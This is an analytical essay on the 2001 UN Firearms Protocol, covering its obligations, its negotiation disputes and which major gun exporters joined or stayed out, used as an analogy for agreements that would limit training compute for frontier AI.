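# Can a treaty on producers work when the largest ones stay out? The UN Firearms Protocol and agreements on frontier AI

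## What the Firearms Protocol requires and how a state becomes bound

The Firearms Protocol is a 2001 United Nations treaty on the making and selling of guns. States that join must treat unlicensed manufacture and smuggling as crimes, ensure that factories mark every gun, keep records, and license shipments across their borders. It is a supply-side treaty, which means it places duties on those who make or export a good rather than on those who use it. The United States, the largest exporter of small arms (guns that one person can carry), never signed it. The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Australia signed but never ratified it.

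The same question arises with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The states that host the leading developers are also reluctant to bind themselves. Some proposals for an AI agreement would limit training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

The main limit of the comparison is that the Protocol regulates how producers make, mark and sell guns but doesn't cap how many they make. A licensed factory that stamps a serial number on each rifle could double its output every year without putting its government in breach. An agreement that capped training compute would instead require producers to make less than they could while rivals outside the agreement carried on. A state's willingness to accept marking rules is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a cap. A state's refusal to accept them is somewhat better evidence that it would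 reject a cap, at least if it objected to the burden itself and not to something specific to guns.

### From signature to obligation

Another treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), sets the rules on how states take on obligations. Under Article 2, a state is a party once it has consented to be bound by a treaty and the treaty is in force for it. Any other state is a "third State", or non-party.

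Signing a treaty is usually only the first step toward being bound by it. A treaty binds on signature alone only if its text or its negotiators provide for that, and Article 17 of the Protocol instead requires signatories to ratify. Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory tells other states that it now accepts the treaty as binding. ("Acceptance" and "approval", which appear in the UN's records for a few countries, have the same effect.) Before ratifying, most governments have to persuade a parliament and amend statutes. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from using its domestic law as an excuse for not performing a treaty, so a careful government changes its law before it ratifies.

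A state that never signed the Protocol can still join by accession, a single act that binds it just as ratification would. Most parties joined this way. The period for signature closed on 12 December 2002, with 52 signatures. The United Nations' most recent status list, the French-language *Protocole contre la fabrication et le trafic illicites d’armes à feu*, shows 126 parties, 81 of which never signed. The latest to join was San Marino, in May 2025. Seven states signed but have never ratified: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Monaco, the Seychelles and the United Kingdom.

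Those seven have very limited obligations towards the treaty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. If a treaty banned a weapon, a signatory that rushed to build a stockpile before ratifying would clearly breach this duty. Because the Firearms Protocol deals with marking and licensing, it is hard to think of an act short of open sabotage that would do so.

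States that did not sign have no duties under the treaty. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention sets the general rule that a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires consent to a duty to be express and in writing. This holds however many other states ratify. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still come to bind non-parties if it becomes customary international law. But custom develops from what states do over time and accept as law, so the parties cannot decide when that will happen.

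A state can also consent to only part of a treaty by making a reservation, a statement that excludes a provision or changes its effect for that state. Before a party licenses an export, the Protocol requires written notice from every transit country that it does not object. Switzerland joined with a reservation, recorded in the United Nations' English status list, under which thirty days of silence count as no objection. The Protocol has no general clause on reservations, so the default rules of the Vienna Convention apply, and a reservation is lawful unless the treaty prohibits it or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. China proposed a general clause late in the talks. According to a footnote in the United Nations' *Revised draft Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2000), most delegations opposed it because the companion treaties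 had no such clause and adding one to the Protocol might change how lawyers read those treaties.

Last comes entry into force, the moment at which a treaty starts to bind the states that have consented to it. Each treaty sets its own condition. Article 18 of the Protocol required forty instruments of ratification or accession, and also that the treaty it supplements, the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, be in force already. The fortieth instrument came from Poland on 4 April 2005, and the Protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 3 July. (Poland had been there at the start as well. According to the Global Initiative's *UNTOC timeline* (2020), named after the usual abbreviation for the crime convention, the Polish president submitted a draft of that convention to the General Assembly in 1996.)

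The Protocol needed forty states to join before it took effect, regardless of how many guns each one made. Grenada, Lesotho and Saint Kitts and Nevis each counted as much as Belgium or Türkiye. Some other treaties make their entry into force depend partly on which states produce the goods they cover. The Protocol had no such condition, so it took effect with both the United States and China outside it. Counting only the number of states gets a treaty started sooner, and it gives a large producer no particular reason to think that staying out delays the treaty.

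### A crime treaty by design

The Protocol came out of a campaign against organised crime, which explains much of its content. In December 1998 the General Assembly set up a committee to draft the crime convention and three protocols, on trafficking in persons, the smuggling of migrants, and firearms. Small Arms Survey (2002), a research group in Geneva, judged that the firearms talks were probably the most difficult of the four. States signed the Convention and the other two protocols in Palermo in December 2000, but the firearms text was not ready because delegates still disagreed about what counts as a firearm, about non-commercial transfers, and about marking. They settled these points at one more session in Vienna, which ended in March 2001, and the General Assembly adopted the Protocol without a vote on 31 May.

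The delay seems to have hurt the Protocol, which missed the collective pressure that had led several countries to sign the other texts at Palermo. Only Mali and Brazil signed it when governments met in New York for a UN conference on small arms a few weeks after its adoption. Small Arms Survey also reported that attention was shifting elsewhere, as a number of governments had come to give human trafficking a much higher priority than gun-running.

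Canada and the United States were among the Protocol's strongest supporters during the talks, though neither is a party. Both had signed the 1997 Organization of American States convention on illicit firearms, which was the model for the UN text. Neither wanted the UN version to resemble arms control, fearing that a comprehensive agreement would be weaker and harder to enforce. A US official called the outcome "law enforcement, not arms control", as Boese reported in *UN General Assembly Adopts Illicit Firearms Protocol*. When China's legislature approved ratification in October 2023, however, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs placed the treaty in the field of "international conventional arms control" in *The NPC Standing Committee Ratified the UN Firearms Protocol* (2023).

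Two gun-owner groups, the National Rifle Association and the World Forum on the Future of Sport Shooting Activities, also took part in the process and shaped the text. According to Small Arms Survey, they kept out any rules on possession within a country. They did not obstruct marking, but the lack of possession rules weakens it, because a mark is only useful if somebody can look it up. The Protocol does not require national registries of gun ownership, which would have helped police follow a weapon after it crossed a border.

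### What a party has to do

Article 3 of the United Nations' *Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* defines a firearm as a portable barrelled weapon that expels a shot, bullet or projectile by the action of an explosive. The negotiators understood "portable" to mean that one person can move or carry the weapon without help. Antiques are exempt, but nothing made after 1899 can count as an antique. The treaty also covers parts, silencers and ammunition. Earlier drafts included grenades, rockets and missiles, but the final text does not, and there was never a plan to include major arms such as tanks and aircraft.

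Each party's first duty, under Article 5, is to criminalise intentional illicit manufacturing and trafficking of firearms, and the intentional falsifying, removing or altering of a gun's markings. It must also criminalise organising or assisting such acts and, as far as its legal system allows, attempting them. Under Article 3, manufacturing is illicit if the maker uses trafficked parts, has no licence, or leaves the gun unmarked, so even a licensed factory manufactures illicitly if it does not mark its guns. A transfer is illicit trafficking if any party concerned has not authorised it or if the guns lack the required marks. This definition covers only movement between the territories of parties, a gap that matters when the producer is not a party. Under Article 4, the provisions on investigation and prosecution apply only where an offence is transnational and involves an organised criminal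 group. The preventive duties apply whether or not those conditions are met.

Under Article 6, the authorities should normally destroy the guns they seize. Article 7 requires each party to keep for at least ten years the information needed to trace a gun: its markings and, for international sales, the dates of the licences, the countries of export, import and transit, the final recipient, and the description and quantity of the goods. Small arms usually stay usable for several decades, as Small Arms Survey pointed out, so a party may lawfully discard the records of a rifle that still works.

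Article 8 requires guns to be marked at three points. At manufacture, a gun must receive a unique mark. At import, it must receive a simple mark from which police can identify the importing country and, where possible, the year. When a government transfers a gun from its own stocks to permanent civilian use, it must make sure the gun bears a mark identifying the transferring country. The purpose is tracing, which means using the marks and records to find where a gun left legal hands. If police in one country recover a pistol made in a second and imported by a third, the factory mark identifies the maker, and the import mark identifies the country that last received the pistol lawfully. Records in those two countries should show how the pistol got from one to the other.

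Article 10 requires each party to have an effective system of export and import licences. Before licensing an export, a party must check that the importing state has issued its own licence and that transit states have said in writing that they do not object. The documents must name the final recipient, and the importing state must confirm that the shipment arrived if the exporting state asks. Parties may use simpler procedures for temporary movements such as a hunting trip. The article does not require a party to refuse any export that meets these conditions, whatever the importing government's record.

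Article 12 requires parties to exchange details of authorised producers, dealers and exporters, smuggling routes and concealment methods, and to respond promptly to tracing requests "within available means". A party that supplies commercially sensitive information can ask the recipient to keep it confidential. Articles 9 and 11 add rules on deactivated guns and on security at factories and in transit. The article on brokers, who arrange deals without necessarily handling the goods, is much weaker. Parties that do not regulate brokers "shall consider" doing so. Small Arms Survey attributed this wording to the many countries, including EU members, that had no such controls at the time and did not want to accept an international standard before they had their own.

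These duties are modest for a binding treaty on guns. In 2002, when few states had ratified, Small Arms Survey concluded that the Protocol "does not raise prevailing benchmarks" and expected it to bring a degree of harmonisation at a low level. That forecast is consistent with the text. A country that already licensed its factories and stamped serial numbers had to adjust forms and statutes and, in some cases, add an import mark. Joining was harder for states with weak administrations, for which even record-keeping was a challenge. If a large exporter stayed out, the cost to its gun industry is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason.

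### Letters or symbols

The dispute that held up the Protocol longest was about what to stamp on a gun. The United States and many other countries wanted a mark that anyone could read, giving the maker's name, the place of manufacture and a serial number. China wanted to keep using geometric symbols, especially to identify manufacturers, and other countries that do not use the Roman alphabet were equally unwilling to abandon an established method. According to Boese, the United States worried that having several marking systems would make it harder to track guns and later prosecute those who trafficked them.

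China's second demand was an exemption for guns made solely for a state's own army or security forces. Its delegation said China could implement the treaty without serious difficulty only if this was granted. Egypt and Pakistan supported China. Other delegations objected that many illicit guns come from military stockpiles, and that an unmarked army rifle is as untraceable after a theft as any other unmarked gun. By the end of the October 2000 session, the United Nations draft was full of brackets and footnotes, with rival formulas for the mark from the European Commission, Canada, Mexico, a working group and the vice-chairman. On the last day the chairman proposed a compromise, which still included two options for military guns.

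The same dispute affected the import mark. Some delegations thought it unnecessary or impracticable, provided that every gun left the factory with an easily readable mark. But many of them would want the import mark if the treaty allowed marks that were hard to read or exempted military guns from marking. The final Article 8 includes the import mark.

The United States eventually gave way on symbols. A party may either require the maker's name, the place and the serial number, or "maintain" an alternative that combines simple geometric symbols with a numeric or alphanumeric code, provided that all states can readily identify the country of manufacture. The word "maintain" lets countries that already used symbols keep them, and Small Arms Survey reads it as barring other countries from adopting them. The final text does not include China's military exemption, and Article 8 refers to "each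 firearm".

The concession on symbols made guns harder to trace. If all markings used letters and numbers, police anywhere could trace a gun to its maker without help from the government that exported it. With symbols, they can be sure only of the country and have to ask its authorities for the rest. Most of the states that use symbols give the key to Interpol, the international police organisation, which reduces the problem. Even so, tracing came to depend more on the goodwill of the producing state, which a treaty on producers cannot take for granted.

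The concession also failed to bring either side in quickly. China signed on 9 December 2002, three days before the deadline, and ratified twenty-one years later, on 19 December 2023. The United States gave up its preferred text to get an agreement but did not sign the Protocol. This suggests that weakening a treaty for a reluctant producer may not get that producer to join soon, although one case cannot show whether China would have joined at all under the stricter rule.

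### Sales between governments

Article 4 creates a larger gap by excluding state-to-state transactions. It also excludes other transfers by a state where applying the Protocol would prejudice a party's right to act in the interest of its national security, consistent with the UN Charter. Article 10 therefore does not cover a sale of ten thousand rifles from one country's defence ministry to another's.

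Colombia led the opposition to this exclusion. It argued that guns one government sells to another reach the illicit market just as commercially sold guns do, so they need the same controls, and that investigators cannot trace guns if no one had to document their sale. The majority thought that including such sales would stretch the treaty too far and bring national security into the talks. A working group suggested a note for the negotiating record that would have narrowed the exclusion slightly, by defining "state-to-state transactions" as only those in which states act in a sovereign capacity. The exclusion would then presumably not cover a state-owned factory selling on the ordinary market.

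The second half of the exclusion concerns guns that a state transfers to non-state recipients, such as rebel groups. Some negotiators wanted an explicit exemption for these transfers, and others wanted the treaty to cover them. The wording on national security and the Charter was a compromise that Small Arms Survey attributes to the United States, which had refused elsewhere to accept a ban on arming non-state groups. The wording is subjective, so in effect each party decides for itself whether a given transfer is covered. Small Arms Survey saw little chance that a court would overrule a government that invoked it. India put on record that it would read the exclusions narrowly, and Colombia rejected them outright.

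On the most natural reading, the exclusion applies to the transaction rather than the gun, so a party's factory must still mark an army rifle when it makes it. But the sale needs no licence or matching import papers, and the party doesn't have to record who received the shipment. The Protocol therefore constrains producers most in commercial sales and least when their own government is the seller.

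### Disputes and checks

If one party thinks that another is breaking the rules, Article 16 requires the two to negotiate. If that fails, either can demand arbitration, and if they have not agreed within six months on how to organise it, either can take the case to the International Court of Justice. However, the third paragraph of the article allows a state to declare, when signing or joining, that it does not accept this procedure. At least fifteen parties have done so, including China, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Algeria and Venezuela. Other parties also have no duty to arbitrate with a state that has opted out.

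The Protocol does not provide for inspections, so it gives nobody the right to enter a factory, check serial numbers against a ledger or audit a licensing office. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep their commitments, therefore depends mostly on evidence that emerges late and by chance. If police seize an unmarked gun or get no answer to a tracing request, that is a sign that some state is not doing its part. Such evidence is better than nothing, because guns and their marks last for decades.

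The parties rely on meetings rather than inspectors. The Conference of the Parties to the crime convention meets every two years and is also supposed to promote and review implementation of the protocols. In 2010 it created a Working Group on Firearms, which exchanges experience and makes recommendations, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. A formal review mechanism for the Convention followed only in October 2018, thirteen years after the Protocol entered into force. The working group's recommendations are mildly worded. Under one recommendation in a United Nations (2024) document, parties "are encouraged to establish appropriate export, import and transit control systems", which Article 10 already required all of them to do.

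## Which large exporters joined, and when

The Protocol has no inspectors and relies on governments to police their own gunmakers, so its effect on the trade depends on which producing states are parties. Customs records give the fullest ranking of those states. *The Authorized Trade in Small Arms* (Florquin and de Oliveira, 2025) adds up what governments reported to UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, for 2019 to 2024. The table below combines that ranking with the dates in the Protocol's register of parties. A state becomes bound thirty days after it deposits its ratification or accession, or from 3 July 2005 if it did so before the Protocol took effect. The paper gives dollar totals for the five largest exporters, and the others all sold less than Brazil.

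| Exporter | Reported exports, 2019–24 (US$ billion) | Signed | Bound from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.7 | never | not bound |
| Italy | 4.3 | 14 November 2001 | 1 September 2006 |
| Türkiye | 3.0 | 28 June 2002 | 3 July 2005 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3 September 2002 | 13 November 2021 |
| Brazil | 2.5 | 11 July 2001 | 30 April 2006 |
| South Korea | under 2.5 | 4 October 2001 | 5 December 2015 |
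| Slovakia | under 2.5 | 26 August 2002 | 3 July 2005 |
| Switzerland | under 2.5 | never (acceded) | 29 December 2012 |
| Czechia | under 2.5 | never (acceded) | 24 October 2013 |
| Spain | under 2.5 | never (acceded) | 11 March 2007 |
| *Top ten only by importers' reports:* | | | |
| Austria | under 2.5 | 12 November 2001 | 8 November 2013 |
| China | under 2.5 | 9 December 2002 | 18 January 2024 |

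Of the ten countries that report the largest exports, only the United States has not joined the Protocol. When the Protocol entered into force, it had 42 parties, including only two of the ten, Türkiye and Slovakia. Brazil, Italy and Spain brought the number to five by the end of 2007. Switzerland, Czechia and South Korea brought it to eight by the end of 2015, and Germany became the ninth in 2021, twenty years after the treaty opened for signature.

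The gap in the middle is more striking when measured by export value. Among the five largest exporters, only Türkiye was a party at the start, and it accounts for about 8% of the exports reported for 2019–24. Brazil and Italy raised the figure to about 25% by September 2006. Germany, the next of the five to join, raised it to about 32% fifteen years later. These percentages apply recent export values to earlier dates, so they don't measure what the treaty covered at the time. The actual shares could have been very different, because the ranking changes quickly. Between 2019 and 2024, Slovakia's reported exports grew 22-fold and South Korea's grew fivefold.

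The ranking also depends on whose reports are used. When it is based on importing countries' reports, China and Austria enter the top ten and Slovakia and Switzerland drop out. The United States is still the only one of the ten outside the Protocol, but the other nine took longer to join. One of the ten was a party in 2005, four were by the end of 2007, seven by the end of 2015, and nine only when China's ratification took effect in January 2024. Importers' reports are probably the better guide to an exporter that discloses little about its own arms sales, so China's late entry likely mattered more than it would appear from exporters' own figures.

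Signing was a poor guide to when a state would join. Türkiye and Slovakia ratified about two years after signing, and Italy and Brazil took a little under five. South Korea took fourteen years, Germany nineteen and China twenty-one. Spain, Switzerland and Czechia never signed but joined before South Korea. The United Kingdom and Canada had signed by 2003, but neither became a party before Spain did.

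The Protocol partly covered some members of the European Union before the dates the table gives for them. The EU joined in its own right in March 2014, because it makes law for its members on trade and on parts of gun policy such as marking and export licences. Its declaration, printed in the United Nations record, applies the Protocol within those powers to all territory where the EU's founding treaty applies. The Protocol therefore covered Germany in part for seven years before Germany ratified. It presumably also covered the United Kingdom in part until the UK left the Union. It still covers Ireland and Malta in part, although neither has joined itself.

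### How much of the trade is outside

Reported exports averaged about $6.6 billion a year over the six years, or roughly $39.6 billion in all. The US total of $8.7 billion is 22% of that. If the United States were the only non-party that exported guns, the parties would account for the other 78%. As a check on the total, the five largest exporters' combined $21.4 billion is 54% of it, which matches the share Florquin and de Oliveira give.

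The United States isn't the only exporter that stayed out, and regional totals put rough limits on how much the others add. The Americas made 31% of reported exports. Subtracting the United States' share and Latin America's 6.3% leaves less than 3% for Canada and the Caribbean. Oceania, which includes Australia, made under 0.5%. Asia made 17%, but Türkiye, which UN statisticians place in Asia, accounts for nearly half of that and South Korea for a good part of the rest, which leaves little for Japan and Israel. The United Kingdom reported less than Spain. A reasonable guess is that non-parties make between a quarter and a third of reported exports.

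Much of the trade goes unreported, however. Governments report to Comtrade voluntarily, and the database omits any shipment that neither the seller nor the buyer declares. Florquin and de Oliveira note that many states report only partly or not at all, and they treat their totals as underestimates. Russia and Israel are probably the largest gaps among non-parties. Both have big arms industries, and Israel is one of the main sources of Latin America's imports, yet neither is among the leading small-arms exporters on either measure. Some of the small arms that allies have donated to Russia and Ukraine may also be missing, because the database records commercial shipments and can miss what armed forces hand over directly.

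Full reporting would probably raise the non-party share, though it is hard to say by how much. It would also add unrecorded Chinese sales to the parties' side. The US's own percentage might well fall, since the total would grow.

Export shares also understate the US role in the market the Protocol was meant to regulate. The United States imported $18.5 billion worth of small arms over the six years, 46% of all reported imports. The second-largest importer, Canada, also a non-party, bought no more than $1.9 billion. More than half of Brazil's exports went to the United States. Together, US imports and exports made up about two-thirds of the reported trade by value, and the treaty binds at most one of the two governments in all of that trade. American factories also sell most of their guns at home. Those sales don't appear in trade statistics, but the marking rule would cover those guns too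 if the United States joined.

Joining does not seem to have reduced the parties' sales, as one would expect from a treaty that doesn't cap output. Reported world exports rose by 86% between 2019 and 2024, from $5 billion to $9.2 billion, while prices rose by 12.5%. Much of the growth followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Florquin and de Oliveira report significant increases for six exporters, all of them parties: Slovakia, South Korea, Türkiye, Spain, Brazil and Italy. The United States is not among them, so its share was probably falling by the end of the period. The figures for 2024 may still change because some states file a year or more late.

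### The states that stayed out

The Protocol has 127 parties: 126 states and the European Union. The United Nations' latest status list shows one fewer because it predates Qatar's accession on 6 March 2026. There were 122 parties before China ratified. UNODC (2024) counted 123 afterwards and described growth as slow but steady. The log of changes to the United Nations treaty shows that Somalia, South Sudan and San Marino joined in the spring of 2025. Of the five newest parties, only China is a large gun exporter. Membership has tripled since 2005, but most of the newcomers make few guns or none, so the number of parties is a poor measure of how much production the treaty covers.

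Seven signatories have never ratified, and none of them is among the ten largest exporters. Iceland signed in November 2001 and Australia in December. Canada, the United Kingdom, Monaco and the Seychelles followed between March and July 2002, and Japan signed on 9 December 2002. Iceland, Monaco and the Seychelles have almost no gun industry, so their failure to ratify barely affects the treaty's coverage. The other four are wealthy states with established licensing systems, so their failure to ratify is harder to attribute to a lack of means.

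A second group never signed or acceded. Apart from the United States, its most important members are Russia and Israel. It also includes Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Egypt, which all have state arms factories. Egypt and Pakistan had backed China over military guns, but unlike China they did not sign once that exemption was gone. Colombia, which had wanted a stricter text, has stayed out as well. Florquin and de Oliveira name seven Latin American countries that can manufacture small arms, and the other six (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela) are all parties.

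### The same test with major arms

Many discussions of the arms trade rank exporters by major arms, not guns. The standard source for these rankings is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Its *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) found that the United States accounted for 42% of world exports of major arms in 2021–25, Russia for 6.8%, Israel for 4.4% and the United Kingdom for 3.4%. All four are outside the Firearms Protocol, and their combined share is about 57%. Adding the smaller shares of Canada, Australia and Iran brings the total close to 58%.

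By this test the Protocol looks like a failure. The five largest suppliers, the United States, France, Russia, Germany and China, made 70% of exports between them, and the Protocol did not bind any of them until March 2019. France acceded that year without having signed, Germany ratified in 2021 and China in 2023. Four of the top ten suppliers are still outside the Protocol, compared with one of the top ten small-arms exporters.

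The two rankings differ mainly because the major-arms and small-arms industries differ. Few countries can build a modern combat aircraft, and the United States dominates that market. At the end of 2025, twelve European states had 466 American F-35s on order or preselected. The United States supplies more major arms than the next seven suppliers combined. In small arms, it sells about twice as much as Italy but less than Italy, Türkiye and Germany combined. A gun factory needs far less capital and technology than an aircraft factory, and much of the demand for guns is civilian. Sporting and hunting guns make up 21% of small-arms imports by value and pistols and revolvers 18%, compared with 6% for military firearms. A country such as Brazil can therefore rank fifth in small arms while supplying 0.3% of major arms.

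The two sets of figures also measure different things, so a country's share in one ranking can't be compared directly with its share in the other. Florquin and de Oliveira add up the dollar values that customs offices recorded. SIPRI uses its own unit, the trend-indicator value, which measures the volume of arms transferred rather than the price paid. Donated weapons count in full, so the SIPRI figures include military aid to Ukraine.

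The small-arms ranking is the right one for judging the Firearms Protocol. Guns, their parts and ammunition make up about 96% of the value of the imports that Florquin and de Oliveira counted. The remaining 4% is light weapons, many of which fall outside the treaty. Customs data can miss transfers between armed forces, but the Protocol exempts most of these. SIPRI's ranking mostly covers goods outside the Protocol, such as warships, and a non-member's exports of these don't affect how well the treaty works.

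### The Arms Trade Treaty

The SIPRI ranking does suit the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2013 and which entered into force in December 2014. The treaty covers both major arms and small arms, and it requires more of exporters than the Protocol does. Before approving a sale, a party must assess whether the buyer might use the arms to commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and it must refuse if the risk is overriding. The table shows where the ten largest suppliers of major arms stand on each treaty.

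| Supplier | Share of major arms exports, 2021–25 | Firearms Protocol | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | never signed | signed 2013, disowned 2019 |
| France | 9.8% | party | party |
| Russia | 6.8% | never signed | never signed |
| Germany | 5.7% | party | party |
| China | 5.6% | party | party since 2020 |
| Italy | 5.1% | party | party |
| Israel | 4.4% | never signed | signed, not ratified |
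| United Kingdom | 3.4% | signed, not ratified | party |
| South Korea | 3.0% | party | party |
| Spain | 2.3% | party | party |

The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in September 2013 but never ratified it. On 18 July 2019 it gave notice that it did not intend to become a party, and the final report of the treaty's August 2026 conference still records that notice. Under the Vienna Convention, such a notice ends a signatory's limited duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The US government had gone further towards joining this treaty than towards joining the Protocol, but the notice left it in roughly the same position on both.

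China, which had not signed the Arms Trade Treaty, acceded to it in July 2020, a year after the American notice, and ratified the Firearms Protocol three years later. The largest exporter's refusal therefore did not keep its rival out of either agreement. This is some evidence against the idea that big producers will join only if the others do, though neither treaty limits how much China may sell.

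Other states also treated the two agreements very differently. The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Australia have gone more than two decades without ratifying the Protocol, but all four are parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. Germany ratified the Arms Trade Treaty less than a year after signing it. By then, more than eleven years had passed since it signed the Protocol, which it still had not ratified. These governments were evidently willing to accept binding rules on arms exports, including stricter ones, so a general dislike of such rules cannot explain why they stayed out of the Protocol or joined it late. Türkiye, by contrast, was one of the first large exporters to join the Protocol, but it has signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it. Eight of the ten largest small-arms exporters are parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, one fewer than are parties to the Protocol.

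Claims about the newer treaty's reach depend heavily on whether they count signatories. Wilton Park's *Universalisation* (2026), a paper from a British conference centre, describes "broad uptake" because 86% of the fifty largest arms exporters are either parties or signatories. That figure includes the United States, which disowned its signature seven years earlier. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026), from the treaty's secretariat, lists 33 of the fifty as parties, 11 as signatories and 5 as states that have not joined. The treaty binds only the parties, which make about 43% of exports of major arms by volume. The signatories make 48.5%, nearly all of it American.

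The Arms Trade Treaty is gaining members slowly. In August 2026 it had 118 parties and 25 signatories that had not ratified it, still including the United States. Another 52 states had neither signed nor joined. Wilton Park counted only seven new parties in five years. The latest are the Gambia, Malawi, Colombia, Vanuatu and Ecuador, none of which is a major exporter. Colombia is still outside the Firearms Protocol.

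Asia has the lowest participation, with 23% of its states as parties, according to Tsheole and Foradori (2026) in *Working Group on Treaty Universalization Co-Chairs' Report to CSP12*. They chaired the group responsible for bringing in new members. At its meeting in March 2026, some parties urged the group to concentrate on states with significant roles in arms supply chains, but when the chairs asked for views on how to carry out their recruitment plan, no delegation wanted to speak. Russia is the largest supplier that has never signed. In October 2026 a Russian diplomat in Geneva said that the country does not plan to join the treaty or take part in its official meetings, according to the state outlet RT's *Россия отказалась присоединяться к Международному договору о торговле оружием* (2026).

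## Why some large producers stayed out and others joined late

Russia has turned down both treaties, so its absence from the Protocol fits a wider pattern. The United States is a stranger case, because its diplomats helped to write the Protocol but their government then neither signed it nor sent it to the Senate. *The United Nations and “Gun Control”* (Browne 2005), a paper for the US Congress, recorded that the government treated the rest of the package differently. The United States signed the crime convention in December 2000. In February 2004 the president sent it to the Senate together with the protocols on trafficking in persons and migrant smuggling, and the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing that June. The United States ratified all three in November 2005, so the gun protocol is the only part of the package it has not joined.

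### A gun treaty waiting since 1998

When the Protocol was ready for signature, the Senate already had another gun treaty before it. In November 1997 the United States had signed the Inter-American convention on illicit firearms (CIFTA, from its Spanish initials), on which negotiators modelled the UN text. President Clinton sent CIFTA to the Senate on 9 June 1998, but by April 2005, Browne noted, the Senate had still not held a hearing on it. Supporters had hoped that a June 2004 hearing on law-enforcement conventions would include it, but the committee left it out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *OAS Firearms Convention*. In 2009 President Obama asked the Senate to take up CIFTA, but the Senate has still not approved it. The Federation's *Obama Urges the Senate to Take Up Key Convention* reported that 29 of the 34 members of the Organization of American States had ratified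 it by then.

Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. If all hundred vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. Senate leaders and the committee chair decide whether to take up a treaty, so one that lacks the votes may never come to a vote. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so CIFTA can remain before the Senate indefinitely without any senator having to vote against it.

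No president sent the Protocol to the Senate, probably because that would have meant asking it to approve a second gun treaty while the first, CIFTA, was stuck there. But this doesn't explain why the United States never signed the Protocol. A president can sign a treaty without the Senate's approval, as Clinton did with CIFTA and the Obama administration later did with the Arms Trade Treaty.

A change of government more likely explains why the United States stayed out. Negotiators finished the Protocol in March 2001, two months after George W. Bush took office. In July his administration's arms control chief, John Bolton, told a UN conference on small arms that "the responsible use of firearms is a legitimate aspect of national life". *The United States Should Withdraw from the U.N.'s Programme of Action* (Bromund, 2020) lists the conditions he set there, including no constraints on legal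 trade and manufacturing and no ban on civilian possession. The United States later added that ammunition must be excluded. These conditions were for the Programme of Action, a non-binding plan that governments adopted at the conference. But the Protocol regulates legal factories and covers ammunition, so an administration with these conditions would have had trouble signing it.

### The gun-rights objection

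After Obama's appeal, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a detailed case against CIFTA, *The OAS Firearms Convention Is Incompatible with American Liberties* (Bromund, Walser and Kopel, 2010). The paper began with licensing. CIFTA treats the unlicensed "manufacture or assembly" of guns, ammunition and "related materials", which include any accessory that fits on a gun, as a crime. US law already requires gunmakers to have a licence, but it counts only the receiver, the frame that holds the firing mechanism, as the gun. Under CIFTA, it argued, a hunter who attached a sling to a rifle, mended it or loaded cartridges at home would need a licence too. Federal agents may inspect a licensed manufacturer's premises once a year without notice, and if almost every gun owner counted as a manufacturer, those premises would be people's homes. Kopel (2009) had already made the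 licensing argument on the website of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby.

They also feared a national register of gun owners, which a 1986 US law forbids. CIFTA doesn't require one, but the Organization of American States had drafted model legislation under which each owner's name would be recorded and kept for thirty years. They thought hostile governments, such as Hugo Chávez's in Venezuela, could then obtain those records through CIFTA's rules on exchanging information. Another clause requires states to criminalise "counseling" an offence. They saw it as a threat to free speech, because it could cover someone who urged the victims of a tyranny to arm themselves.

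The critics' broadest complaint about CIFTA was that it threatened US sovereignty. Because the treaty has no enforcement mechanism, they expected the United States to keep its promises while other parties ignored theirs. They also argued that where the Constitution prevented the United States from complying, campaigners could use the unmet duty to argue for stricter laws at home. They called the treaty "an end run around domestic obstacles to gun control". The NRA's Wayne LaPierre had warned more crudely in 2001 that "international gun banners want every gun". Two US senators objected to the Arms Trade Treaty on similar grounds in The Washington Times (2013), writing that the Senate would reject any arms treaty that did not secure "our country's sovereignty and protect our citizens' individual freedoms".

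CIFTA's defenders point to its preamble, which says that the treaty does not commit states to pass laws on gun ownership, possession or trade "of a wholly domestic character". Bromund and colleagues replied, correctly, that the preamble leaves out manufacture and assembly. They also argued that in a global economy officials can describe almost nothing as wholly domestic. But they conceded that the model legislation is optional. They also accepted that reservations could cure most of the constitutional defects, as Opinio Juris' *Is the OAS Firearms Convention Unconstitutional?* (2010), a post on an international law blog, pointed out. They doubted that Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, would make those reservations or defend them in court, and they thought the reservations would leave little of the treaty's core. The dispute was therefore partly about the wording and partly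 about whether gun owners could trust the officials who would apply it.

The case against CIFTA applies only partly to the UN Protocol. The Protocol is narrower on accessories, covering only silencers and parts essential to a gun's operation, so it excludes slings and scopes. It also leaves the licensing of parts manufacture to domestic law. Loading cartridges at home is more of a problem, because the Protocol counts unlicensed manufacture of ammunition as illicit. The Protocol also gives gun owners less reassurance on speech and possession. It requires states to criminalise counselling an offence, without CIFTA's proviso that this is subject to each state's constitutional principles, and it lacks CIFTA's disclaimer about domestic ownership. A reservation could probably deal with most of these objections, but it is unclear whether that would win over enough senators.

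The opposition comes mainly from gun owners, and the cost to gunmakers plays only a small part. American manufacturers already need licences, and Bromund and colleagues complain that the Clinton administration changed US regulations to comply with parts of CIFTA without waiting for the Senate.

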